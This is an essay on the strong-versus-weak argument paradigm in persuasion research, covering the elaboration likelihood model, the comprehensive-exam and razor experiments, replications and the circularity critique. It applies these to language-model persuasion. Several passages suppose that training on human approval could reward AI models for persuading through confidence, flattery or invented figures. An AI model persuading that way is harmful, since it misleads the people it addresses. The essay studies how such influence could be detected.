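# Strong and weak arguments as a test of whether AI persuasion works through reasons

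## What the test is and what a result would mean

Psychologists have a standard test of whether a message changes minds through the reasons it gives. They write two messages in favour of the same position, one with strong arguments and one with weak arguments, assign people at random to one or the other, and compare how far the two groups' views move. If the reasons are what persuade people, the strong message should move its audience further. The design dates from around 1980, when the messages were taped speeches and printed advertisements. Researchers have since begun to study whether reasons also explain persuasion by language models, the artificial intelligence (AI) systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can write a persuasive essay on almost any topic or argue a point in conversation.

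The answer matters because developers often train these systems with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare two responses from a model and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they preferred. A rater may prefer a response because its argument is good, or because it sounds confident or flatters her. Her choice doesn't record which, so training may reward influence of any kind. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) quotes the philosopher Claudia Mills, whose description of human manipulators fits this incentive: they judge arguments "not by their quality but by their efficacy". Whether this training pushes a model towards good arguments therefore depends a good deal on whether good arguments are what persuades people, which an experiment can measure.

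### Responding to reasons

Here, a change of belief is *reason-responsive* if it would have been smaller, or would not have happened, had the reasons offered been worse. The idea comes from the philosophy of moral responsibility, where John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave it its most influential form in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They wrote about actions rather than beliefs, and asked what control people need over their actions to deserve praise or blame. They answered that the process in the person that actually produces the action, which they called the "mechanism", must respond to reasons.

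*Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*, a paper that tests the theory against research on autism, compares standards for how responsive the mechanism must be. A strongly responsive mechanism leads a person to recognise every sufficient reason to act otherwise, and to act on it. That standard is too high, because a shoplifter who knows that stealing is wrong and steals anyway would fail it and so escape blame. A weakly responsive mechanism need respond in only one possible scenario. That is too low, because it would cover a shoplifter who can resist stealing only when a teenager happens to be reading a particular novel in the café next door.

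Fischer and Ravizza therefore divided the capacity in two. *Receptivity* is the ability to recognise reasons. They required it to follow a pattern that an outsider could understand, which means the person has to see "why one reason is stronger than another". *Reactivity* is the ability to act on the reasons one recognises, and they required only that the person respond in at least one scenario.

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* shows why the pattern matters. Matilda is enjoying a waltz and would not stop for $100, but she needs money and would stop for $1,000. If she would also stop for any larger sum, she is responding to reasons in an intelligible way. If she would stop for exactly $1,000 but not for $1,001, she is not. Similarly, a reader who would be convinced by a small, careless drug trial but not by a large, careful one does not seem to be responding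 to the strength of the evidence. Comparing strong and weak arguments tests whether beliefs follow the intelligible pattern, with people changing their minds more as the arguments get better.

For a single reader, the question is whether she would have changed her mind as much if the arguments had been bad. According to the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person's response to reasons in hypothetical situations is evidence that her actual conduct was also a response to reasons. Likewise, if a reader would have changed her mind less after bad arguments, the quality of the good ones was among the causes of the change.

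The reverse inference is less safe, as a well-known kind of thought experiment shows. In one example, Frank Zappa is playing the banjo because he wants to. Without his knowledge, Jerry Garcia stands ready to make him play if he shows any sign of stopping. Zappa would have played no matter what reasons he had to stop, but he played for his own reasons. Fischer solves this by removing Garcia from the story and asking how the mechanism that actually led Zappa to play would have responded to reasons to stop.

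Readers can also have a standby of this sort. Suppose a woman follows an argument closely and accepts it because it is good, but would have trusted the author's confident manner if the argument had been too muddled to follow. Her belief would have changed just as much either way, so by the definition above the change was not reason-responsive, even though reasons produced it. A philosopher can stipulate that the mechanism stays fixed, but an experimenter can only change the text and see what happens, so the experiment only approximates the philosophers' counterfactual.

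Reason-responsiveness is also closely related to manipulation. In a later work, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Gorin defines manipulation as "a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons". The experiment provides evidence about whether the influence tracks reasons, but not about whether any failure to track them is deliberate, so it can't detect manipulation on its own.

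*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle 1996) defines manipulative action by the influencer's intention, as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals the influencer accepts for them. Drawing someone's attention to a true but irrelevant fact in order to mislead is manipulative on this definition. A sincere racist who stirs up racial fear is not manipulating anyone, although Noggle thinks what he does may be worse. No measurement of an audience can tell these cases apart. Whether a language model has intentions of the relevant kind is disputed. The experiment has the advantage of not needing to settle that question, but for the same reason it cannot show that a model is manipulative in Noggle's sense.

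### The elaboration likelihood model

Most uses of the design rest on the elaboration likelihood model (ELM), a theory of when argument quality should matter. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed it in 1981, using *elaboration* to mean how much a person thinks about the content of a message. Psychologists had earlier explained persuasion by the thoughts people have in response to a message. That approach worked for attentive audiences, but *Psychological processes underlying persuasion* recounts that many studies found attitudes also change when people hardly think about the message. The ELM was meant to cover both cases.

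O'Keefe's *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion* describes the theory's two "routes" to persuasion. On the central route, elaboration is high, meaning that the reader examines the evidence and compares it with what she remembers and with arguments she thinks up herself. How far her view shifts depends on whether the resulting thoughts are mostly favourable, which depends partly on whether she already leaned towards the position and partly on how good the arguments are.

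On the peripheral route, elaboration is low and the reader relies on a simple rule. She may trust credible people, assume that what others believe is probably true, or go along with someone she likes. Petty and Cacioppo call the features that trigger such rules peripheral cues. The routes are the two ends of a continuum, and a moderately attentive reader will use some of each.

A reader's place on the continuum depends on motivation and ability. People are more motivated to think when the topic affects them personally, which psychologists call *involvement*, and some people enjoy thinking more than others. Prior knowledge makes an argument easier to examine, and distraction makes it harder. Experimenters have distracted listeners by adding static or beeps to a recording or by having them monitor a bank of flashing lights.

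Petty and Cacioppo hold that as elaboration rises, argument quality makes more difference and cues such as the source's credibility make less, though their theory allows both to have some effect on attentive and inattentive readers alike. Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model, the main rival, does not require cues to matter less as elaboration rises, because it allows the two kinds of processing to occur together and add up. If an experiment finds a strong effect of the source's reputation, Petty and Cacioppo's theory suggests that people were not thinking hard, whereas on Chaiken's model they may have weighed the arguments carefully and also trusted the source.

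### The basic design

The experimenter picks one position, such as that a university should introduce a new fee, and writes a strong and a weak case for it. Both versions must ask for the same thing. If the strong version argued for a small fee and the weak version for a large one, readers might prefer the strong version just because they object less to a small fee. The versions should also match in length and tone, because a long or confident text can impress a reader who has not followed the argument. The versions then differ only in *argument quality*, meaning how well the arguments support the position, and each study has to state how it judges this. Petty and Cacioppo judged it by the favourable thoughts that the arguments evoked in a pilot sample, a standard that has been criticised as circular.

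Experimenters usually vary elaboration by varying how involved participants are in the issue. In JoVE's video demonstration of the original method, participants listen to recorded arguments about a policy change. Some learn that the change will affect them soon, others that it won't take effect for some time. The recordings differ in argument quality and source expertise. Participants believe they are assessing the sound quality, which keeps them from guessing the purpose of the experiment. Another group hears no message and serves as a baseline.

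Petty and Cacioppo predict an interaction, meaning that the size of one effect depends on another variable. The difference in persuasion between strong and weak arguments should be larger when involvement is high. Cues such as the source's expertise should have a larger effect when involvement is low.

Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, found both halves of this pattern. They showed undergraduates a magazine advertisement for a disposable razor under high or low involvement with the product. The advertisement gave strong or weak arguments and featured sports celebrities or average citizens as endorsers. Argument quality affected attitudes more when involvement was high, and the choice of endorser affected them more when involvement was low.

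A strong message might outperform a weak one because of an accidental difference, such as more pleasant wording. If the gap widens when people have reason to think harder, as the theory predicts, that explanation becomes less likely. Pleasant wording should matter most to people who are reading carelessly.

### A worked example

The *quality effect* is the belief change after the strong version minus the belief change after the weak version, with the position held fixed. Suppose that people rate their agreement with a proposal from 0 to 100. The average is 50 in the group that reads nothing, 56 after weak arguments and 60 after strong ones. The belief changes are then 6 and 10 points, and the quality effect is

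(60 − 50) − (56 − 50) = 60 − 56 = 4.

Of the 10 points that the strong message produced, 4 depended on its arguments being strong rather than weak. The baseline doesn't affect this 4-point difference between the messages, but the difference would be hard to interpret without it. If the baseline had been 56, the weak message would have had no effect, and the strong message's whole effect would have depended on the quality of its arguments. If the baseline had been 58, the weak message would have moved people 2 points away from the proposal.

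The other 6 points may also come from reasoning, rather than from manipulation or some other influence, because weak arguments are rarely empty. O'Keefe observes that the strong and weak messages in ELM research differ in such things as how relevant the evidence is, whether its sources have an interest in the outcome, and how desirable the promised benefits are. A message can do poorly on all of these and still give readers some reason to agree. If the weak arguments in the example warranted a shift of 6 points and the strong ones a shift of 10, a perfectly rational audience would shift by exactly those amounts.

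Advocacy is also evidence. Someone who knows nothing about a proposal learns from the message that a person who has apparently studied it thinks it worth defending. O'Keefe argues that relying on credibility or consensus in this way is often rational, because knowledge is specialised, nobody can scrutinise everything, and other people may have had time to think about an issue that we have not. He also denies that peripheral persuasion is intrinsically less rational than central persuasion, since it would not be sensible to think as hard about choosing a candy bar as about choosing a career.

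This defence is weaker for AI. Advocacy is informative only if the advocate would have been less likely to argue for the position had it been false. When an experimenter or a customer has told a language model which side to take, its choice of side is no evidence that the side is right, but a reader who doesn't know about the instruction may treat it as evidence. Part of the 6 points could then come from this mistake, though it is a reasonable one given what the reader knows.

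Some of the remaining movement may be non-rational without being manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on manipulation gives the example of dressing up for an interview. This provides little evidence of what a candidate is like from day to day, but hardly anyone would call it manipulative. A weak argument can also prompt good reasoning, because a reader who sees a poor case for a proposal may think of a better one herself. The 6 points are a mixture of these effects, and separating them takes further comparisons, such as between a source that participants know is reliable and one that they know was told what to argue.

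The averages conceal something else. Suppose that half the participants in the example had high involvement and half had low, with these results:

| Involvement | No message | Weak arguments | Strong arguments | Quality effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 54 | 62 | 8 |
| Low | 50 | 58 | 58 | 0 |
| Both together | 50 | 56 | 60 | 4 |

The overall quality effect is still 4, but any given reader may not have responded to quality by that amount. Involved readers moved 8 points more after reading the strong arguments than after reading the weak ones, while uninvolved readers moved 8 points whichever version they read. The difference between the two quality effects, 8 − 0 = 8, is the interaction that Petty and Cacioppo predict.

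If strong arguments move readers 8 points more than weak ones on average, every reader might have moved 8 points less after weak arguments, or a fifth of them might have moved 40 points less and the rest just as much. The average could even include some readers who would have found the weak version more convincing. Each person reads only one version, so no one can observe what she would have thought after reading the other. Giving her both does not help much, because she would read the second with the first in mind. The experiment therefore estimates how much a group's beliefs depended on argument quality, but it cannot show whether reasons changed any particular participant's mind.

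### Listener, persuader and situation

Researchers can compare strong and weak arguments to learn about the listener, the persuader or the situation, but a result about one does not apply to the others.

If the question is about listeners, the experimenter supplies the messages and tests whether people can tell good support from bad. They may notice some flaws and miss others. O'Keefe points out that even careful readers seem to give a single example too much weight compared with statistics about many cases. The same audience might therefore show a large quality effect when the weak version cites irrelevant evidence and almost none when it relies on one striking anecdote.

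Showing that listeners can tell strong arguments from weak ones does not show what an AI system would do when free to choose its own means of persuasion. Gorin imagines a candidate, Green, who cares only about global warming and knows that she cannot win on that issue. She adopts whatever other positions are popular, argues for them persuasively, wins, and then carries out environmental policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin adds that her popular positions may even be the right ones. Her voters responded to good reasons, and an experiment that replaced her arguments with worse ones could well find that the worse ones were much less persuasive. In Gorin's view, she still manipulated her voters, because she chose the reasons for their usefulness to her and would have used bad ones if they had worked better.

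A persuader can also mislead by omission. One of Noggle's examples is a charity appeal that collects for a good cause but doesn't mention that a very high percentage of the money goes on overheads, including large salaries. Making the stated reasons better or worse doesn't change the omission, so the quality effect does not reflect it. Learning about a persuader's method requires examining what it says and leaves out, and how that changes when poor arguments would serve its purpose better. If a model is trained on human approval, its method depends partly on how its raters respond to argument quality. Training has some tendency to produce good arguments if raters reward them, but much less if raters cannot tell them from poor ones.

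The result can depend on the situation, even with the same listener and persuader. A person who reads an AI system's case for a tax reform in the week before a referendum may examine every claim. The same person reading it on a phone with the television on may take in little more than its confident tone. Participants in an experiment fall somewhere between these cases, since they have agreed to read the message and expect questions about it. If that makes them more attentive than ordinary users, the experiment will overstate how much argument quality matters in ordinary use. But if they don't care about the topic, it may understate how much quality would matter to people with something at stake.

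## The comprehensive-exam experiments and the charge of circularity

Many of the early experiments with strong and weak arguments used the same proposal, that university students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject to graduate. Petty, Cacioppo and their colleagues wrote arguments for it around 1980 and kept using them for years. Students tend to dislike the idea, which leaves room to persuade them.

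### Sorting the arguments

*A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak'* (2002) reprints one of the strong arguments, which cites a five-year study at Duke University. After Duke introduced the exam, its undergraduates' grade point average rose by 31%, while grades at comparable universities without the exam rose by 8%. Its conclusion is that the exam probably makes students work harder and staff teach better, and that other universities could expect the same benefits. One of the weak arguments is that a friend of the author had to take such an exam and now holds a prestigious academic post. Another lists an increase in students' anxiety among the exam's effects.

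Petty and Cacioppo labelled the Duke argument strong because of how a pilot sample responded to it, though most people would also call it the better argument. The sample read a pool of arguments, thought about them and listed their thoughts. A reader of the Duke argument might write that the comparison with other universities is convincing, while a reader of the argument about the friend might write that one person's career proves nothing. An argument counted as strong if the thoughts were mostly favourable and weak if they were mostly unfavourable. Quality in this sense is *pretested strength*. O'Keefe quotes Petty and Cacioppo's acknowledgement that they had "ignored the specific qualities that render some arguments cogent and others specious".

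### The 1981 experiment

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, played the arguments to 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri. The students believed that the university's new chancellor had asked for policy recommendations and that they were rating the recordings for a campus radio station. The experimenters told half of them that any changes would take effect the following year, and the other half that this would happen in ten years, long after they had left. They also told half that the recording was based on a report by a class at a local high school, and the other half that it came from the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, led by a Princeton professor.

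Every recording contained eight arguments, read by the same man. Petty and colleagues kept the number constant because Chaiken had earlier compared messages with two and six arguments, and listeners could tell those apart without thinking about the content. Pilot ratings showed that neither the strong nor the weak version was harder to follow.

The students then gave their own opinion of the exam. The table shows each group's average opinion in standardised units, where higher numbers are more favourable.

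| Exam would start | Source | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | Carnegie Commission | 0.64 | −0.38 | 1.02 |
| Next year | High school class | 0.61 | −0.58 | 1.19 |
| In ten years | Carnegie Commission | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| In ten years | High school class | −0.12 | −0.64 | 0.52 |

Averaged over the two sources, the effect of argument quality was about 1.1 among students who might have to take the exam and 0.3 among those who would not. The source had a larger effect on the students who would not have to take it. Attributing the report to the Carnegie Commission rather than to schoolchildren raised approval by about 0.7 when the exam was ten years away, but only by about 0.1 when it was a year away. Both interactions were statistically significant and in the direction that the elaboration likelihood model predicts.

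A comparison group who heard no recording averaged −0.18. Only two groups were significantly more favourable than this, and both consisted of involved students who had heard strong arguments. Involved students ended up about 0.8 above the comparison group after strong arguments and about 0.3 below it after weak ones, so roughly a quarter of the 1.1-point quality effect came from weak arguments putting people off. That fraction is uncertain, because the drop was not statistically significant and the comparison group had only 18 members, whom the researchers recruited about two years later. But the weak messages may have made students less favourable, rather than merely failing to persuade them.

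Better delivery of the strong recordings cannot explain the result, because students rated the voice slightly better on the weak ones. Memory probably doesn't explain it either. Students recalled about four of the strong arguments and three of the weak ones, but within each version, those who recalled more did not agree more.

The students also rated the speaker's qualifications on an 11-point scale. The Carnegie label raised this rating by 1.1 points, and strong arguments raised it by 2.7. Some students may therefore have judged from the arguments that the speaker was competent, and then trusted him. Such a change of mind would still be reason-responsive, because students would have trusted him less if his arguments had been worse, but it would not mean they had accepted each argument on its merits.

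### The razor advertisement

In the razor experiment, published in 1983, Petty and colleagues gave 160 students a booklet of twelve advertisements, including one for the fictitious Edge razor. Students in the high-involvement group expected to choose a razor brand as a gift and learned that Edge would soon be on sale in their town. The others expected to choose a toothpaste and learned that Edge was being tested only on the East Coast.

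In the strong version, the razor had a coating to prevent nicks and rust and a ribbed handle that would not slip, and it gave twice as many close shaves as its nearest competitor in direct tests. In the weak version, it floated in water, came in various sizes, shapes and colours, gave "no more nicks or cuts than its competition", and could be used only once, "but will be memorable".

Students rated the razor on a scale from −4 to +4. Among involved students, the average rating was about 1.9 after the strong advertisement and −1.2 after the weak one, a quality effect of 3.1. Among uninvolved students, the averages were 1.4 and 0.5, a quality effect of 0.9. Sports celebrities raised ratings by about 1.1 points among uninvolved students but had no reliable effect among involved students. Strong arguments also made students more willing to buy the razor, but celebrities did not.

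Petty and colleagues also asked students to list their thoughts about the advertisement, hoping to observe elaboration directly. The students listed only about one thought each, and neither involvement nor argument quality made a difference. The researchers blamed the delay, because students had looked through all twelve advertisements before listing anything. The evidence that involved students had thought harder about the razor was therefore the larger effect that argument quality had on them.

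### Later tests

Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis combined 134 effects from earlier studies. According to Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, it broadly confirmed the theory's central prediction. This is good evidence that the pattern was not limited to students in Missouri. A meta-analysis can still overstate an effect if researchers are more likely to publish experiments that worked. Large replications avoid this problem because the researchers commit to reporting whatever they find.

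The replication dispute concerns a 1983 version of the experiment by Cacioppo, Petty and Morris, which compared people by their *need for cognition*, meaning how much they enjoy thinking. Macmillan's *Need for Cognition*, a textbook publisher's summary, reports that students with a high need for cognition favoured the exam more after strong arguments than after weak ones, and that argument strength had less effect on students with a low need for cognition.

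Many Labs 3, a project in which about twenty research sites repeated ten published findings, included the first study from that paper. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records the outcome as mixed. The 2,365 participants did find the strong arguments more compelling, but argument quality accounted for only about 3% of the variation in their judgements, compared with 59% in the original. In the original, people who enjoyed thinking were also more sensitive to argument quality, and this interaction with need for cognition accounted for 17% of the variation. In the replication, the interaction was indistinguishable from zero.

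Petty and Cacioppo replied that the replication's procedure had limitations. Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) tested this by comparing the Many Labs procedure with a revised one, and they found the interaction only with the revised version. *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* (Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues, 2017) repeated that comparison at nine sites with 1,219 participants. The study found the interaction under the revised procedure, but it accounted for only about 2.5% of the variation. The study could not confirm that the revised procedure worked better than the Many Labs one.

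The interaction probably exists but is much smaller than the early experiments suggested, at least when researchers compare people by need for cognition. The replications did not vary involvement, so they did not test the 1981 and 1983 results. They still give a reason to doubt that those effects were as large as reported, since the early experiments had only about twenty people in each group. Many Labs measured how compelling people found the arguments. Someone can find an argument compelling and still oppose the exam, so the remaining 3% is not an estimate of the effect on belief.

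### The charge of circularity

Even a perfectly reliable effect would be open to an objection that O'Keefe made in 1990, in a passage that *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak'* quotes. The reasoning behind it runs as follows:

1. Petty and Cacioppo call an argument strong if it evokes mostly favourable thoughts in people who think about it carefully.
2. People with high elaboration are people who think about the message carefully.
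3. When people think carefully, their opinions follow their thoughts.
4. Therefore people with high elaboration will find strong arguments more persuasive than weak ones.

If this is right, nobody needs an experiment to establish the conclusion. O'Keefe compared it to reporting that "Bachelors have been found to be unmarried." He also asked what researchers would say if strong arguments failed to persuade attentive people. He thought they would keep the theory and conclude that the arguments had not really been strong, or that the people had not really been attentive.

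The third step is a claim about psychology, so the conclusion is not quite true by definition. A student might have only admiring thoughts about the Duke study and still refuse to support an exam that could stop her graduating. The pilot sample's reactions might also fail to predict those of other students. But ruling out these possibilities teaches us little. A successful experiment shows that arguments which produced favourable thoughts in one group of attentive people produced favourable opinions in another, but not that either group recognised good arguments.

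The theory's distinction between arguments and cues is similarly flexible. Before the razor experiment, Petty and Cacioppo ran one with a shampoo advertisement, varying the attractiveness of the endorsers. They expected attractiveness to matter mainly to uninvolved students, but it mattered just as much to involved ones. Petty and colleagues later suggested that an endorser's beautiful hair could be evidence that the shampoo works, and that attractiveness had therefore served as an argument. This is plausible, and they responded by choosing a cue for the razor study that was irrelevant to the product. But the theory is hard to refute if its proponents can reclassify a cue as an argument after seeing the results.

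### Quality as a measuring tool

Petty and several co-authors answered this kind of criticism in 1993. They said they used argument quality to detect elaboration and had not offered a theory of what makes an argument good. To test whether distraction stops people thinking, a researcher needs two messages that thoughtful people react to differently. If the difference in persuasion shrinks under distraction, she can infer that people were thinking less. She doesn't need to know why the thoughtful people preferred one message to make that inference.

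An optician's chart works in the same way. The optician chooses letters that people with good eyesight can tell apart, then uses them to find out whether a patient has good eyesight. This is not circular, although it would be circular to test people with good eyesight and report their ability to read the chart as a discovery.

Petty and his co-authors also pointed out that the predicted interaction can fail to appear. The pretest shows how people react when they think about the arguments, but it does not determine who will think about them. Muzafer Sherif's social judgment theory, influential at the time, held that people who are highly involved in an issue reject a wider range of positions, which suggests that involved students would be harder to persuade whichever arguments they heard. In the 1981 experiment, they were instead easier to persuade with strong arguments and harder to persuade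 only with weak ones.

The replication dispute supports both sides to some extent. In Many Labs 3 the strong arguments did better overall but the predicted interaction did not appear, so the prediction isn't a tautology. The defenders then questioned the procedure, much as O'Keefe had said they would. But Luttrell, Petty and Xu turned that defence into a prediction that others could test, and part of it failed. Researchers who were protecting a definition would have had no reason to make a testable prediction.

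Petty and his co-authors are therefore right that pretested arguments can measure elaboration, and O'Keefe is right that the same experiments cannot establish that thoughtful people prefer good arguments. Researchers measuring elaboration assume they already know how thoughtful people react to the two messages. They cannot assume this when testing whether thoughtful people respond to quality, so they need a way to judge quality that does not depend on those reactions.

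O'Keefe accepts that the strong exam arguments look better by ordinary standards, and he considers this the most plausible explanation of why they persuade. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* later confirmed that they look better, using a checklist from argumentation theory. But O'Keefe distinguishes the question of what makes these particular messages persuasive from that of what role good arguments play in persuasion. The two questions have the same answer only if the strong messages persuade *because* they are better. Since the strong and weak messages differ in many respects at once, some other difference could be responsible.

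### What researchers have called weak

*The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality* (Hoeken, Hornikx and Linders, 2020) examined the weak arguments in published studies and found that they were weak in different ways. In some, the stated consequence was less favourable than in the strong version. In others, it was irrelevant to the participants. In the rest, it was undesirable, which made the argument a counterargument.

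Weak arguments range from modest reasons for a position to reasons against it. In one study, the strong argument was that a video recorder would give exceptional picture quality, and the weak argument was that the quality would be adequate, which is still a modest reason to buy the recorder. A razor's ability to float is hardly a reason to buy it. The claim that an exam will make students more anxious is, for most students, a reason to vote against the exam.

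These differences change what a quality effect means. Suppose that people's support for a proposal averages 50 with no message and 60 after strong arguments. If the weak version gives modest support and moves people to 54, the quality effect is 6. If the weak version is irrelevant and leaves them at 50, the effect is 10. If it consists of counterarguments and moves them to 42, the effect is 18. The strong message is equally persuasive in all three cases, and the audience may be equally discerning.

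A student who turns against the exam on hearing that it causes anxiety is responding sensibly to a reason. She can do so simply because she prefers to feel calm, without noticing any weakness in the support for a claim, such as a small sample or a missing comparison. A large quality effect from materials like these therefore shows that people prefer good consequences to bad ones, but they could still be completely indifferent to evidence. Hoeken and colleagues add that the practice limits the advice researchers can give to people who design messages, because knowing that strong arguments work is of no use without knowing what makes them strong.

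### When a trick counts as a strong argument

The defence of pretested strength as a measuring tool helps much less when the aim is to find out whether belief change is reason-responsive. A researcher can detect elaboration using any difference that thoughtful people react to, but whether they are responding to reasons depends on what that difference is.

Suppose a researcher has two messages in favour of a new medicine. One describes a careful trial that found a modest benefit. The other says the medicine doubles the chance of recovery, but omits that the chance rises only from one in a thousand to two in a thousand. Pilot readers think hard about both and prefer the second, so she labels it strong. In the main experiment, average belief that the medicine is worth taking is 50 with no message, 54 after the careful trial and 60 after the misleading statistic. The quality effect is 60 − 54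 = 6 if the pretest determines which message is strong, but 54 − 60 = −6 if strength means how well a message supports its conclusion. The experiment would therefore seem to show that people respond to good reasons, even though the worse argument persuaded them more.

The ELM's interaction would not reveal the mistake. If involved readers study the statistic closely while uninvolved readers skim past it, the gap between the messages will widen with involvement, as the theory predicts. The pretest screens out some tricks, because pilot readers who think carefully should see through empty flattery, but misleading evidence that withstands ordinary scrutiny will pass.

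The exam arguments are open to doubt. On the usual American 4-point scale, a 31% rise would take a grade point average of 3.0 to 3.9, so nearly everyone would be getting top marks. A careful reader might wonder whether Duke had started grading more generously. An argument also doesn't have to be true to count as strong. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986), Petty and Cacioppo say that experimenters can choose topics for which strong arguments are available, "even if that requires fabricating information". Invented studies can still be used to measure elaboration, but they don't give anyone a good reason to support an exam.

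Petty and Cacioppo define an argument in a similarly permissive way, as any information that helps a person judge the merits of something on the dimensions that matter to her. They give the example of a cigarette advertisement showing a couple on horseback in the mountains. For teenage smokers who want to look rugged, they write, the scenery may be product-relevant information that prompts favourable thoughts and lasting changes of attitude, while for non-smokers over fifty it may be only a pleasant cue. This is reasonable as psychology, since people want different things from a product. But by this standard a teenager persuaded by the scenery has followed the central route, and a critic can call the advertisement manipulative without contradicting the theory.

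Petty and Cacioppo describe central processing as thoughtful but not necessarily rational. They compare a person processing this way to a student who works hard on an exam question and may still get it wrong. They also hold that attitudes formed this way last longer and resist later arguments better. If so, a misleading argument that survives careful thought may do more lasting harm than a celebrity's endorsement.

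### AI messages and pilot rankings

The same problem is sharper when researchers sort AI-written messages by how well they persuade. A language model can write 200 messages in favour of a tax reform in minutes. A researcher could test each on a pilot group, label the 20 that change the most minds "strong" and the 20 that change the fewest "weak", and show both sets to new participants. The strong set will very probably persuade more of them. Its lead may shrink, since some messages will have done well in the pilot by luck, but any lead that remains will show only that messages that persuaded one group also persuade another.

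Here the researcher sorts arguments by the outcome she is going to measure, which is closer to being truly circular than the exam experiments were. Petty and Cacioppo sorted arguments by the thoughts they evoked and then measured opinions, so they at least tested a link between the two. A reward model trained on belief change is a program that learns to predict which messages will persuade people, and it would automate the sorting by outcome.

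Messages may rank at the top because they cite better evidence, or because they are longer, sound more certain or include invented figures. The ranking would be the same in each case. If the gap between the sets is larger for attentive readers than for inattentive ones, a confident tone becomes a less likely explanation. Invented figures could still explain the gap, since attentive readers are more likely to notice and remember them.

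### Asking readers how strong an argument is

Some researchers ask readers to rate the arguments instead. *An exploratory test of an intuitive evaluation method of perceived argument strength* (Hornikx, Weerman and Hoeken, 2022) describes a nine-item scale that Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2011, partly because listing and coding thoughts is laborious and subjective. The items cover such things as whether the argument is plausible and important, whether it prompted positive or negative thoughts, and how good it is overall. Zhao and colleagues tried the scale on public service announcements against smoking and drugs. Ratings correlated closely with thought-listing results, and people who rated the arguments higher had more favourable attitudes to the message's position.

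The scale measures *perceived argument strength*, which Hornikx and colleagues distinguish from quality, a property of the argument itself. The two are related. In their own experiment, 121 people in the Netherlands read arguments for policies such as subsidising eco-friendly washing machines. The researchers varied how beneficial the claimed consequences were and how good the evidence for them was, for example by citing an impartial or a biased expert. Ratings on the scale changed with these variations and predicted how far people accepted the claims. Quick ratings under time pressure, which the researchers hoped would capture people's intuitions, did not prove valid.

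People asked to rate an argument may call it strong because they already agree with its conclusion. Hornikx and colleagues reduced this problem by having each person rate the arguments for some claims and report how far they accepted other claims. In most experiments the same person does both for the same claim. For example, the students in the 1981 experiment gave their opinion of the exam before they rated the arguments for it. They gave the strong arguments 8.9 out of 11 and the weak ones 4.5. This manipulation check confirms that they noticed a difference, but it cannot show that the difference was one of quality, because it relies on the same kind of judgement as the pretest.

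For AI messages, a correlation between perceived strength and belief change is therefore weak evidence that good reasons persuaded people. A fabricated statistic can make a message both seem stronger and persuade more. Manipulation that imitates good reasoning should be rated especially highly, since it works by looking like a good argument. A researcher can learn more from ratings by comparing them with an independent standard. Suppose readers rate a message that cites an invented study as highly as one that cites a real study, and the two change their minds equally. She then learns that these readers are not detecting the defect, which she could not have learned from the ratings or the belief change alone.

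## The Nijmegen experiments on desirable and likely consequences

People usually argue for a policy by claiming that it will have some consequence and that the consequence would be good. *The Argumentative Structure Of Some Persuasive Appeal Variations* (2010) cites an analysis of 20 public information brochures, all of which used this kind of argument, while only six appealed to an authority. Such an argument can be weak because the policy is unlikely to produce the consequence or because the consequence isn't worth much. Students want a higher starting salary, for example, but they have little reason to expect an exam to raise theirs if the only evidence is one graduate's word. Student anxiety would be a poor argument for an exam even with excellent evidence that the exam would cause it.

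*Desirability* is how good the claimed consequence is, and *likelihood* is how probable it is that the proposal will lead to that consequence. Older papers call these "argument valence" and "argument strength", which is confusing because an argument with high "strength" in this sense may be a bad reason to adopt the proposal. In the 2000s, researchers at Nijmegen in the Netherlands varied the two separately and took their standards from argumentation theory, as O'Keefe had suggested.

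### How the two combine

The usual way to combine desirability and likelihood is the expectancy-value formula, which psychologists associate with Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen. A person's attitude *A* to a proposal is the sum, over all the consequences she has in mind, of how likely she thinks each one is (*b*) multiplied by how good she thinks it would be (*e*):

A = b₁e₁ + b₂e₂ + … + bₙeₙ

Suppose a student rates consequences from −5 (terrible) to +5 (excellent). She already thinks there is a 50% chance that the exam would cause her stress, which she rates −2. One message tells her that the exam will raise starting salaries. She rates that +5 but gives it only a 40% chance. Another message tells her that departments will write clearer course guides, which she rates +2.5 and thinks 80% likely. Her attitude after each message would be:

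Salaries: (0.4 × 5) + (0.5 × −2) = 2 − 1 = 1

Course guides: (0.8 × 2.5) + (0.5 × −2) = 2 − 1 = 1

The messages persuade her equally because the first describes a large benefit that she doubts and the second a small one that she expects. If better evidence convinced her that the salary rise was 80% likely, her attitude after the first message would rise from 1 to 3. Better evidence that the exam causes stress would make her less favourable. Good evidence for a consequence therefore helps a proposal only when people want that consequence.

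People may not do anything like this arithmetic, but the formula is a useful benchmark. It gives the attitude of someone who takes both components into account, which an experimenter can compare with the attitudes of real readers.

### What separates the strong and weak exam arguments

Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, drew on Fishbein and Ajzen's work to examine Petty and Cacioppo's exam arguments. They asked people to rate how good or bad each claimed consequence was, and how likely the exam was to produce it. The strong arguments scored higher than the weak ones on desirability, but the two sets did not differ on likelihood. Areni and Lutz concluded that Petty and Cacioppo had varied only desirability. They also suggested that readers might miss differences in likelihood because it is easy to see that a higher salary would be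 welcome, but working out whether an exam would lead to one takes more thought.

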